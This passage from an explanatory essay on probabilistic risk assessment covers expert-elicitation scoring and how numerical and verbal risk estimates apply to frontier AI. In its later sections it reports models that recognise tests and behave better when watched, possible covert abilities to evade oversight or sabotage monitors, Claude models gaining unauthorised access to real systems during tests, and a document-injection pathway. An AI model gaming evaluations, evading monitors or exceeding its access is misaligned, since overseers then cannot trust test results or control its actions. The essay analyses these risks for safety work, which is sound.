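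The team that counted barriers came to nearly opposite conclusions, putting the bursting truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how good each barrier is. A simple version of Leveson's ranking by controls could go wrong in the same way. Nobody checked either ranking against real accidents, so the agreement among the six teams may partly reflect shared habits and similar data.

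The simulator study compared predicted rankings with how crews performed. For the leaking-tube tasks, the predictions taken together put the four hardest in the right order. But individual teams often got the order wrong, and some gave very similar probabilities to tasks of very different difficulty. A single team's ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which risks are very large or very small, but a poor basis for choosing between risks near the middle.

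### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Much of the disagreement between teams comes from judgment, and Leveson holds that people are "really terrible at estimating risk", especially likelihood. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method of expert elicitation (the formal collection of probability judgments) that measures how good each expert is at making those judgments.

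Each expert answers the questions of interest and also test questions from the same field, whose answers only the analysts know. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated past changes in food prices before they forecast future ones. In the usual form of the method, an expert gives three values for each quantity. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

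These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them. With *N* test questions, *p* for these ideal shares and *s* for the shares that actually occurred, the analyst calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

adding up over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

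Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, which is ideal and gives a score of 1. The second expert is overconfident, and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers fall outside this expert's ranges, when only two should. The formula gives about 12.4, and the score is 0.006.

A well-calibrated expert's ranges can still be too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a score for how informative, or narrow, the ranges are. The product is the expert's weight in the combined answer. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were twice as informative, that expert would get only about 1% of the total weight. Experts who score below a threshold get no weight (*Aggregating predictions from experts*, 2019).

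The results partly support Leveson's view of human judgment. In *Expert elicitation* (2018), Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that 227 of 320 experts, answering questions about their own fields, had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. But the other 93 did acceptably well, and the method can identify them.

Whether good scores carry over to new questions is harder to establish, because the true answers to the important questions often never become known. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore calculated the experts' weights from 80% of the test questions and checked the combined answers on the rest. Weighting by performance scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness, because its ranges were about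 twice as informative. Its calibration on the new questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting, which is a drawback in safety work, where overconfidence can be more dangerous than vagueness.

Other researchers have tested Cooke's method on the same kind of data. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared it with a rival way of combining experts' judgments across 45 studies, leaving out one test question at a time. The rival method predicted the missing answer better in most cases, though its advantage over Cooke's method was smaller than its advantage over equal weights or a randomly chosen expert.

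*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the calibration score can also penalize a perfect expert. If someone knows every answer and centres each range on it, the true values never fall in the outer intervals, although 10% of them should. With 20 questions, and the true values split evenly above and below the expert's middle values, that expert would score only 0.24. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, so one mistake counts several times if several questions depend on the same fact. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

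Cooke's method is a good answer to the claim that expert judgment is too poor to use, because an organization can find out which of its experts are overconfident before it relies on them. But the results apply only to questions similar to those in the test. An expert who estimates pump failure rates well has not shown any skill at judging whether a new program's requirements contain a dangerous mistake. A test of 20 questions also can't show whether someone can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

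### Flaws that the organizers supplied or left out

Most of these tests leave out the causes that worry Leveson. The ASSURANCE project excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so its teams were estimating how often pipes, tanks and unloading arms fail. That should be the easiest part of the work, because databases of past failures exist. The teams' poor agreement gives little reason to expect better figures for hidden design flaws or bad management.

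The simulator study came closer, since false water-level readings misled the crews much as the indicator lights misled the operator of the Air Force system. But the analysts knew about the false readings from the scenario description, so they only had to estimate how crews would respond. In the terms used earlier for design flaws, the study tested their estimates of the probability of failure given the flaw. It did not test whether anyone would think of the flaw or how well the analysts could estimate its probability.

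*Digital I&C PSA* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024) compares six organizations' models of the same digital control system, including failures of its software, in an imaginary nuclear plant. The comparison can show where the models differ and why, but not which one is right, because an imaginary plant has no failure record to check them against.

Real accidents test every part of a risk assessment at once. At Three Mile Island, a light showed operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Inserting Chernobyl's control rods to shut down the reactor could briefly increase its power. The owners of Fukushima had put off acting on an internal estimate of a tsunami much larger than the plant could withstand. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA had seen warning signs on earlier flights and kept flying. Design or management contributed to all five accidents,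 which fits Leveson's complaint in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that standard PRA rests on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

These five accidents are nearly all the direct evidence on how well the totals for shuttles and reactors allow for such causes. They are enough to discredit the most optimistic estimates, but far too few to show whether anyone can tell a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal design flaw from one with a 1 in 100 chance. In defence of PRA, Vesely and colleagues similarly argue that a single failure cannot show that an assessment got the causes wrong, but by the same reasoning it cannot show that the assessment got them right.

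A better test would use flaws that are found more often than accidents happen. Before an independent review of 100 subsystems, assessors could estimate the probability that reviewers will find a dangerous mistake in each subsystem's requirements. If they said 20% for every subsystem and the reviewers found mistakes in 40, the assessors would clearly have been overconfident in the designs. Managers could run similar tests on skipped checks or overdue repairs. The results would show whether the people supplying the inputs can judge design and management at all, though they would not validate a figure of one in a million.

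## Can useful probabilities be elicited for frontier AI hazards?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Analysts estimating its dangers have no past catastrophes to count, and a model has no valves or pumps whose failure rates they could look up. The companies that build the models mostly rate the risks in words. But since 2025, several research groups have asked experts for numerical estimates, and a laboratory trial has tested some of them.

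### A version of PRA for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the usual methods need changes. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network that way. A model may also fail in ways that nobody included in a fault tree.

The framework therefore begins with a broad search for hazards. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both what the model does too well, such as planning a cyberattack, and what it does badly, such as following safety guidelines. A model with both problems may carry out an unsafe plan competently.

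Assessors then trace a risk pathway, a chain of steps from some feature of the model to a harm. In one example, a model consults a collection of documents that outsiders can add to. An attacker adds a document containing hidden instructions. The model reads it while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to someone who should not have it. Assessors follow such chains forward from the model and backward from the harm, much as they would with event trees and fault trees.

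A simple pathway might have the probability

P(harm) = P(the model has the capability) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 for the steps gives an overall probability of one in 1,000. Assessors assign this probability to one of nine likelihood levels, which run from better than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, and assign the harm to one of six severity levels. Tests can inform the estimate for a single step. For example, if testers posing as attackers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a real attacker is to do so. Assessors who use a Bayesian network have to state their priors, which shows colleagues where they disagree.

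Each team member first makes estimates alone. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their assumptions and revise. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. The members need not agree, and the framework keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. Its headline rating is the highest risk level of any scenario.

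These rules guard against understating a danger, but the team as a whole may not believe the resulting probability. If five assessors say one in 10,000 and a sixth makes a respectable case for one in 100, the team records one in 100. A model with one scenario at the top level also gets the same headline rating as a model with fifty, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each level.

In the last step, assessors read the risk level from a matrix of severity and likelihood. Numerical odds remove some of the vagueness Leveson criticizes in such matrices, but the odds still come from judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the figures will be imprecise, that another team may not reproduce them, and that no method can fully cover dangers nobody has imagined. They ask assessors to record the quality of the evidence beside each estimate, much like a strength-of-knowledge rating.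 When they published the framework, its workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they left it to future studies to examine how consistently different teams would apply the framework.

### What experts say about AI-enabled cyberattacks

The research organization SaferAI has gone further and collected estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) started with one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already gained access through a deceptive email must create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%.

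At a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a benchmark for AI models. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed if that was the hardest one their AI model could solve. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Opinions differed widely, which is unsurprising because the experts had only 15 minutes to infer a crime's chance of success from a hacking exercise.

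In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then modelled nine complete attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

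For every quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adopts this format because it reduces overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. They differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability.

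Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's have reason to be less sure of them, so they should give wider ranges. But the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. The correlation shows how the experts handled disagreement but does not measure their calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

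Multiplying four factors also turns modest disagreements into large ones. If one expert thinks AI raises each factor by 20% and another thinks 50%, the first expects total damage to double and the second expects it to rise fivefold.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario had estimates from both human experts and the model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the model's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

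In two scenarios the calculated risk was lower with the AI of the time than without it. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the attackers' way. Another lay in how the language model stated its ranges. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack without AI most likely costs its victim $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $20 million. The mean is $4 million. For an attack with AI, the language model raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2.5 million. The mean falls to $1.3 million, even though the new estimate was supposed to show attacks getting worse. Murray and colleagues found this narrowing themselves. They present all their results as illustrations and advise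 against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They published the numbers anyway so that other experts could see exactly where they disagreed, which is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. Two experts may both say that AI will help attackers "a lot" and discover only from their figures that one means 20% and the other 400%.

### Forecasts of epidemics, and a trial to check them

Biology has provided a better test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

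Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

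The 1.5% figure implied that o3's result should raise the estimated risk fivefold. The institute soon ran another survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were different, so individual forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. But once the condition was met, a regulator relying on the first panel's conditional forecast would have used a risk estimate five times as high as the second panel's.

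The second survey also asked about something researchers were about to measure. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

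| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages imply that about five people succeeded in the first group and four in the second, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But it was large enough to refute the typical forecast. If 27% of novices with language models could do the tasks, the chance of only four successes among roughly 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even the superforecasters' 16% was probably too high.

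AI matched virologists on a written test years earlier than experts had expected, but it then helped novices with laboratory work much less than they had expected. An assessment that relied on such experts for both judgments would contain errors in opposite directions, much like the simulator study's predictions about control room crews. The trial did not test newer models, which are more capable. After seeing its results, the forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate among people using AI.

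Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be justified, because a laboratory leak or a trained biologist could cause an outbreak, and neither risk depends on what novices can do.

Parry and colleagues also picked out the 15 people who had done best on the questions with known answers, an approach similar to Cooke's method of scoring experts but simpler. These people still disagreed widely on the question that matters most for policy, the risk of an outbreak. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 72-fold difference.

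### Too few experts, and language models in their place

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), written with help from several people who developed these methods, draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to describe the methods' problems, including a shortage of suitable experts. Participants thought that meaningful estimates required people who understood both AI and the relevant field, such as virology, and that such people were very rare. The laboratory trial supports their concern, since the virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results. Superforecasters might fill part of the gap, but participants doubted whether they could judge highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI skill helps with one step of a cyberattack.

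Language models are cheap and always available, which explains the interest in using them as stand-in experts. Jackson and colleagues cite work showing that the models' estimates can be coherent and plausible in direction, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Agreement with human experts would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts disagree and may be wrong. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, since a model that was dangerous in the way the assessors feared might give a misleading answer.

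The account also criticizes many risk models for treating the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an assessor gives the attacker an even chance at each. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but half the time if one underlying skill decides all five. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so the second assumption may often be closer to the truth. Modelling the connections is laborious, however, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the chance that each step succeeds given success at the one before.

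Leveson's complaint about omitted causes applies especially here. Workshop participants thought many current AI risk models give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small selection of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

Nobody can compare the totals with outcomes either, since the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single steps in randomized trials like Active Site's, and comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. If the models disagree about the expected damage but agree on which safeguard prevents most of it, a company can still act on that agreement. The ammonia plant study gives this idea some support, although its teams agreed mainly about the top and bottom of their rankings.

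### How much confidence does a safety case deserve?

Another proposal is to attach probabilities to a safety case, the structured assurance argument described earlier. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help attackers. For a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which must be true, the paper calculates that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only 70%.

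These calculations multiply the components as if they were independent. That assumption hardly matters when confidence in each of the seven components is 99.3%, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to at most 4.9%. It matters a great deal at 95%, where the overall confidence could be as low as 65% if the doubts never coincide, or as high as 95% if they always do.

A complete safety case would be larger. An argument with 100 independent components would need about 99.95% confidence in each, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a judgment about future events. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier formulas had the same problem with large arguments. Developers could support the same claim with several different lines of argument, so that one mistake would not defeat it. They could also make weaker claims, since "the chance of damage above a certain sum is below 1%"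 is easier to defend than "there is no risk".

Barrett and colleagues had language models play all the experts in a Delphi exercise, so that other people could repeat it and inspect the reasoning. The resulting probabilities were reproducible but could still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought the attempt improved the safety case because it made people look for reasons to doubt it. Defenders of PRA say much the same about nuclear plants.

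### A test that the model may recognize

Many claims in a safety case rest on tests of the model's behaviour, and Bayes' theorem shows how much a passed test is worth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, such as a readiness to sabotage the software that monitors it. A sound model passes the test 95% of the time, and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of a flaw is

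(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If flawed models pass 90% of the time, the same result lowers the probability only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

The model's score is the same in both cases, but the probability that a flawed model would get that score differs, and the test itself does not measure that probability.

A flawed model could pass this often if it behaved well whenever it recognized a test. Participants in the 2026 workshop gave models' awareness of being evaluated as one reason to worry about test results. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that testers who act as attackers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

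A test can still be informative when models suspect they are being tested. A sound model may suspect a test as often as a flawed one and pass because it would have behaved well anyway. The test becomes less informative if flawed models behave better because they suspect it. If a flawed model recognized the test 93% of the time, and passed as often as a sound model when it did and 20% of the time when it did not, its overall pass rate would be about 90%, as in the second calculation. Assessors who know only how often models voice suspicion cannot tell whether it changes how flawed models behave.

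More tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose two assessors both start with a 10% chance that a model is flawed, and the model then passes ten tests. An assessor who was certain that flawed models pass 20% of the time would now put the chance of a flaw at about one in 50 million. An assessor who thought it equally likely that flawed models pass 20% or 90% of the time would still put it at about 3%. Nearly all of the first assessor's confidence came from assuming that the pass rate for flawed models was 20%.

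A failed test is still informative. One failure raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 64% with the 20% pass rate, and to 18% with the 90% rate. As with wrong requirements in conventional software, developers also need evidence that a flawed system would be unlikely to produce. They can look for it in situations that a model would find harder to recognize as tests, for example by examining records of its ordinary work.

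### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe fit for policy?

Most of the estimates so far concern limited events, such as a ransomware attack or a laboratory task. The sharpest public dispute is over the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on such figures. A forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a well-tested theory, or use personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no adequate theory, so forecasters have only personal judgment, which nobody can check.

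Forecasts of frontier AI hazards differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A good record on ordinary questions is not enough to show which group is right. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 100 events whose true probability is one in 10,000. Most likely none of them happens, and the forecaster scores almost the same as someone who gave the correct figure.

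In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price had already defended the use of rough probabilities against a different opponent, an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI causes today. Price accepts that the probabilities are imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgments. He argues that this is common in risk management, and that people who must choose have no alternative, because doing nothing is also a choice.

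Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, and the AI experts' 3% is 300,000 times higher. On this view, the danger should be taken seriously whichever estimate is closer to the truth.

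Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a small chance of an enormous disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it relies on estimates they distrust. His advice to listen to the experts would not settle much either, since he acknowledges that major figures in AI are on both sides.

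Narayanan and Kapoor can also agree that governments have to choose. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The outbreak forecasts show how much a policy's value can vary across such a range. Before the laboratory results came out, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard would be worth $25 million a year at the lower figure, $1.5 billion at the median of 0.3%, and $5 billion at the upper figure.

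If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, officials should adopt it on any of these estimates, but if it costs $1 billion, the decision depends on which forecaster they believe. Price's argument shows that they cannot avoid that decision by calling the numbers unreliable, because rejecting the safeguard amounts to betting that the risk is low. But the argument does not help them choose between 0.005% and 1%. Repeating Active Site's trial with current models, for which the forecasters have already recorded predictions, would probably help them more than another survey.

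## What do AI developers' risk reports show when they use words instead of numbers?

Companies that build frontier AI must decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to release, and they mostly record their answers in words. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research.

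Anthropic had measurements to draw on. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its automated behaviour audits, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 had taken the situation for a test and let that influence a choice. The share for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. But someone still has to decide what such figures imply about the risk of a catastrophe. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls such ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees with this one.

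### How the argument for "low" works

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, sets out the reasoning. It resembles a PRA. The expected harm depends on how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much damage it would do, and whether anyone would stop it in time. Anthropic fills in these factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would someone prevent a catastrophe? |
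|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in some contexts only | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic attaches no percentages to these claims, so readers have to supply their own. In the American intelligence standard described earlier, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. A reader who used that range, and took "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, would put the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and goes unchecked at between 2% and 8%. Taking "very unlikely" to mean one in 1,000 instead would give 0.04%. Anthropic's wording fits both estimates, though the company may well mean something closer to the lower one.

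Anthropic gives four lines of evidence that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each support "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to cause trouble and a review of the training the models actually received each support "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each line alone would lower an open-minded reader's probability from 50% to the corresponding figure. Together, the four lines would lower it to about 1.8% if they are independent, but only to 20% if they all repeat the same evidence.

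The four lines do share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight on purpose. A model that had them could have misbehaved both in tests and in ordinary use without anyone noticing. Giving numbers would require Anthropic to state how much the four lines overlap, though it would not remove this weakness.

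Anthropic lists ways its rating could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, recognize tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. In other work, Anthropic says it would consider harm from AI errors or sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Outsiders can roughly check whether such conditions hold, which makes "very unlikely" easier to challenge.

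### One model, two ratings

Anthropic has rated the risk of misalignment repeatedly during 2026:

| Month | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

In April Anthropic had to add a qualification because the risk had risen but stayed in the same category. In June the summary of the Mythos 5 assessment gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low", the rating in the main text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to the August report for its rating. The table doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 is more or less dangerous than Opus 5.5.

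The August change is the most revealing because Anthropic raised its risk rating for Mythos 5 from "very low" to "low" within two months. Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, but it thought the evidence might still support "very low". The new rating could mean that Anthropic expected more harm, or that it trusted its earlier judgment less.

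Aven would have Anthropic report the probability separately from the strength of the knowledge behind it, perhaps as a very low probability with weaker knowledge. A Bayesian would answer that doubt can raise the probability itself. Suppose Anthropic had been 99% sure that the risk was one in 10,000 and saw a 1% chance that it was one in 100. The overall risk would be about two in 10,000. If the incidents raised that 1% to 10%, the overall risk would rise to about 11 in 10,000, although one in 10,000 would still be by far the most likely value. Readers would learn more from either form of reporting than they did from the change of word.

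Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model gained access to another organization's systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing old tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first review missed because it left out a set of transcripts. That case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened before Anthropic published its risk report on the model in February.

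The August report also disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months in a system that contractors used. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million and reports that Anthropic revised its February verdict as a result. The inactive filters were an organizational hazard much like the disabled safety equipment at Bhopal, though no comparable harm followed. A numerical probability would have been wrong for the same reason as the verbal verdict if it had assumed that the filters were working.

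### Ratings at OpenAI and in the EU Code

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses words, but to rate a model's capabilities. It calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it gives no figures for likelihood.

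OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability. "High" describes what the model could do without those safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Two equally dangerous models could therefore be rated "High" by OpenAI and "low" by Anthropic. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoids part of this problem because a single independent evaluator of AI models, METR, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

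European rules do not require a number either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A company can give one word such as "moderate", a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. The matrix entry has all the faults that Leveson finds in the military's risk matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code and can meet this part of it with ratings in words.

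### What a number would add, and what it could spoil

Anthropic's ratings give some support to the claim that people who refuse to use numbers make the same judgments without showing them. The ratings don't show how large the risk is, but Anthropic discloses much of its reasoning, and outsiders have criticized that reasoning without needing a percentage. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research.

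In August, a numerical threshold clarified a dispute over the same risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling of the pace of its research because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Readers can see that the best estimate is just below the threshold and that the range extends well above it, which they could not have seen if the threshold had been "a large acceleration".

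Measurements are less useful without a stated threshold. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help expert teams with difficult biology, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

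If developers gave probabilities, others could also score their forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to use the result, but Anthropic could have forecast in February how likely it was to discover, by August, that a model had entered a real system without permission. If it had said 1%, the July review would have counted heavily against its judgment of such risks. A rating of "very low" for catastrophic harm was not a prediction about smaller incidents.

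The same incidents show how readers can come to trust a number too much. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the later search included so much activity in which a break-in was never likely. A company could truthfully publish either figure, and a reader who saw only one would probably take it as the rate at which such incidents happen.

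A numerical threshold also gives a company a reason to prefer measurement methods that keep its results below the threshold, such as a method that gives a speed-up of 1.9 if 2.0 would bring stricter obligations. In the August report, Anthropic also updated this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Companies may have good reasons for such revisions, but they make successive reports harder to compare. A company that uses verbal ratings may likewise prefer "low" to "moderate", and it is harder to show that this choice was wrong.

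Independent review offers some protection if the reviewers are free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its November review, METR had far more access, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

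### STPA applied to an AI agent

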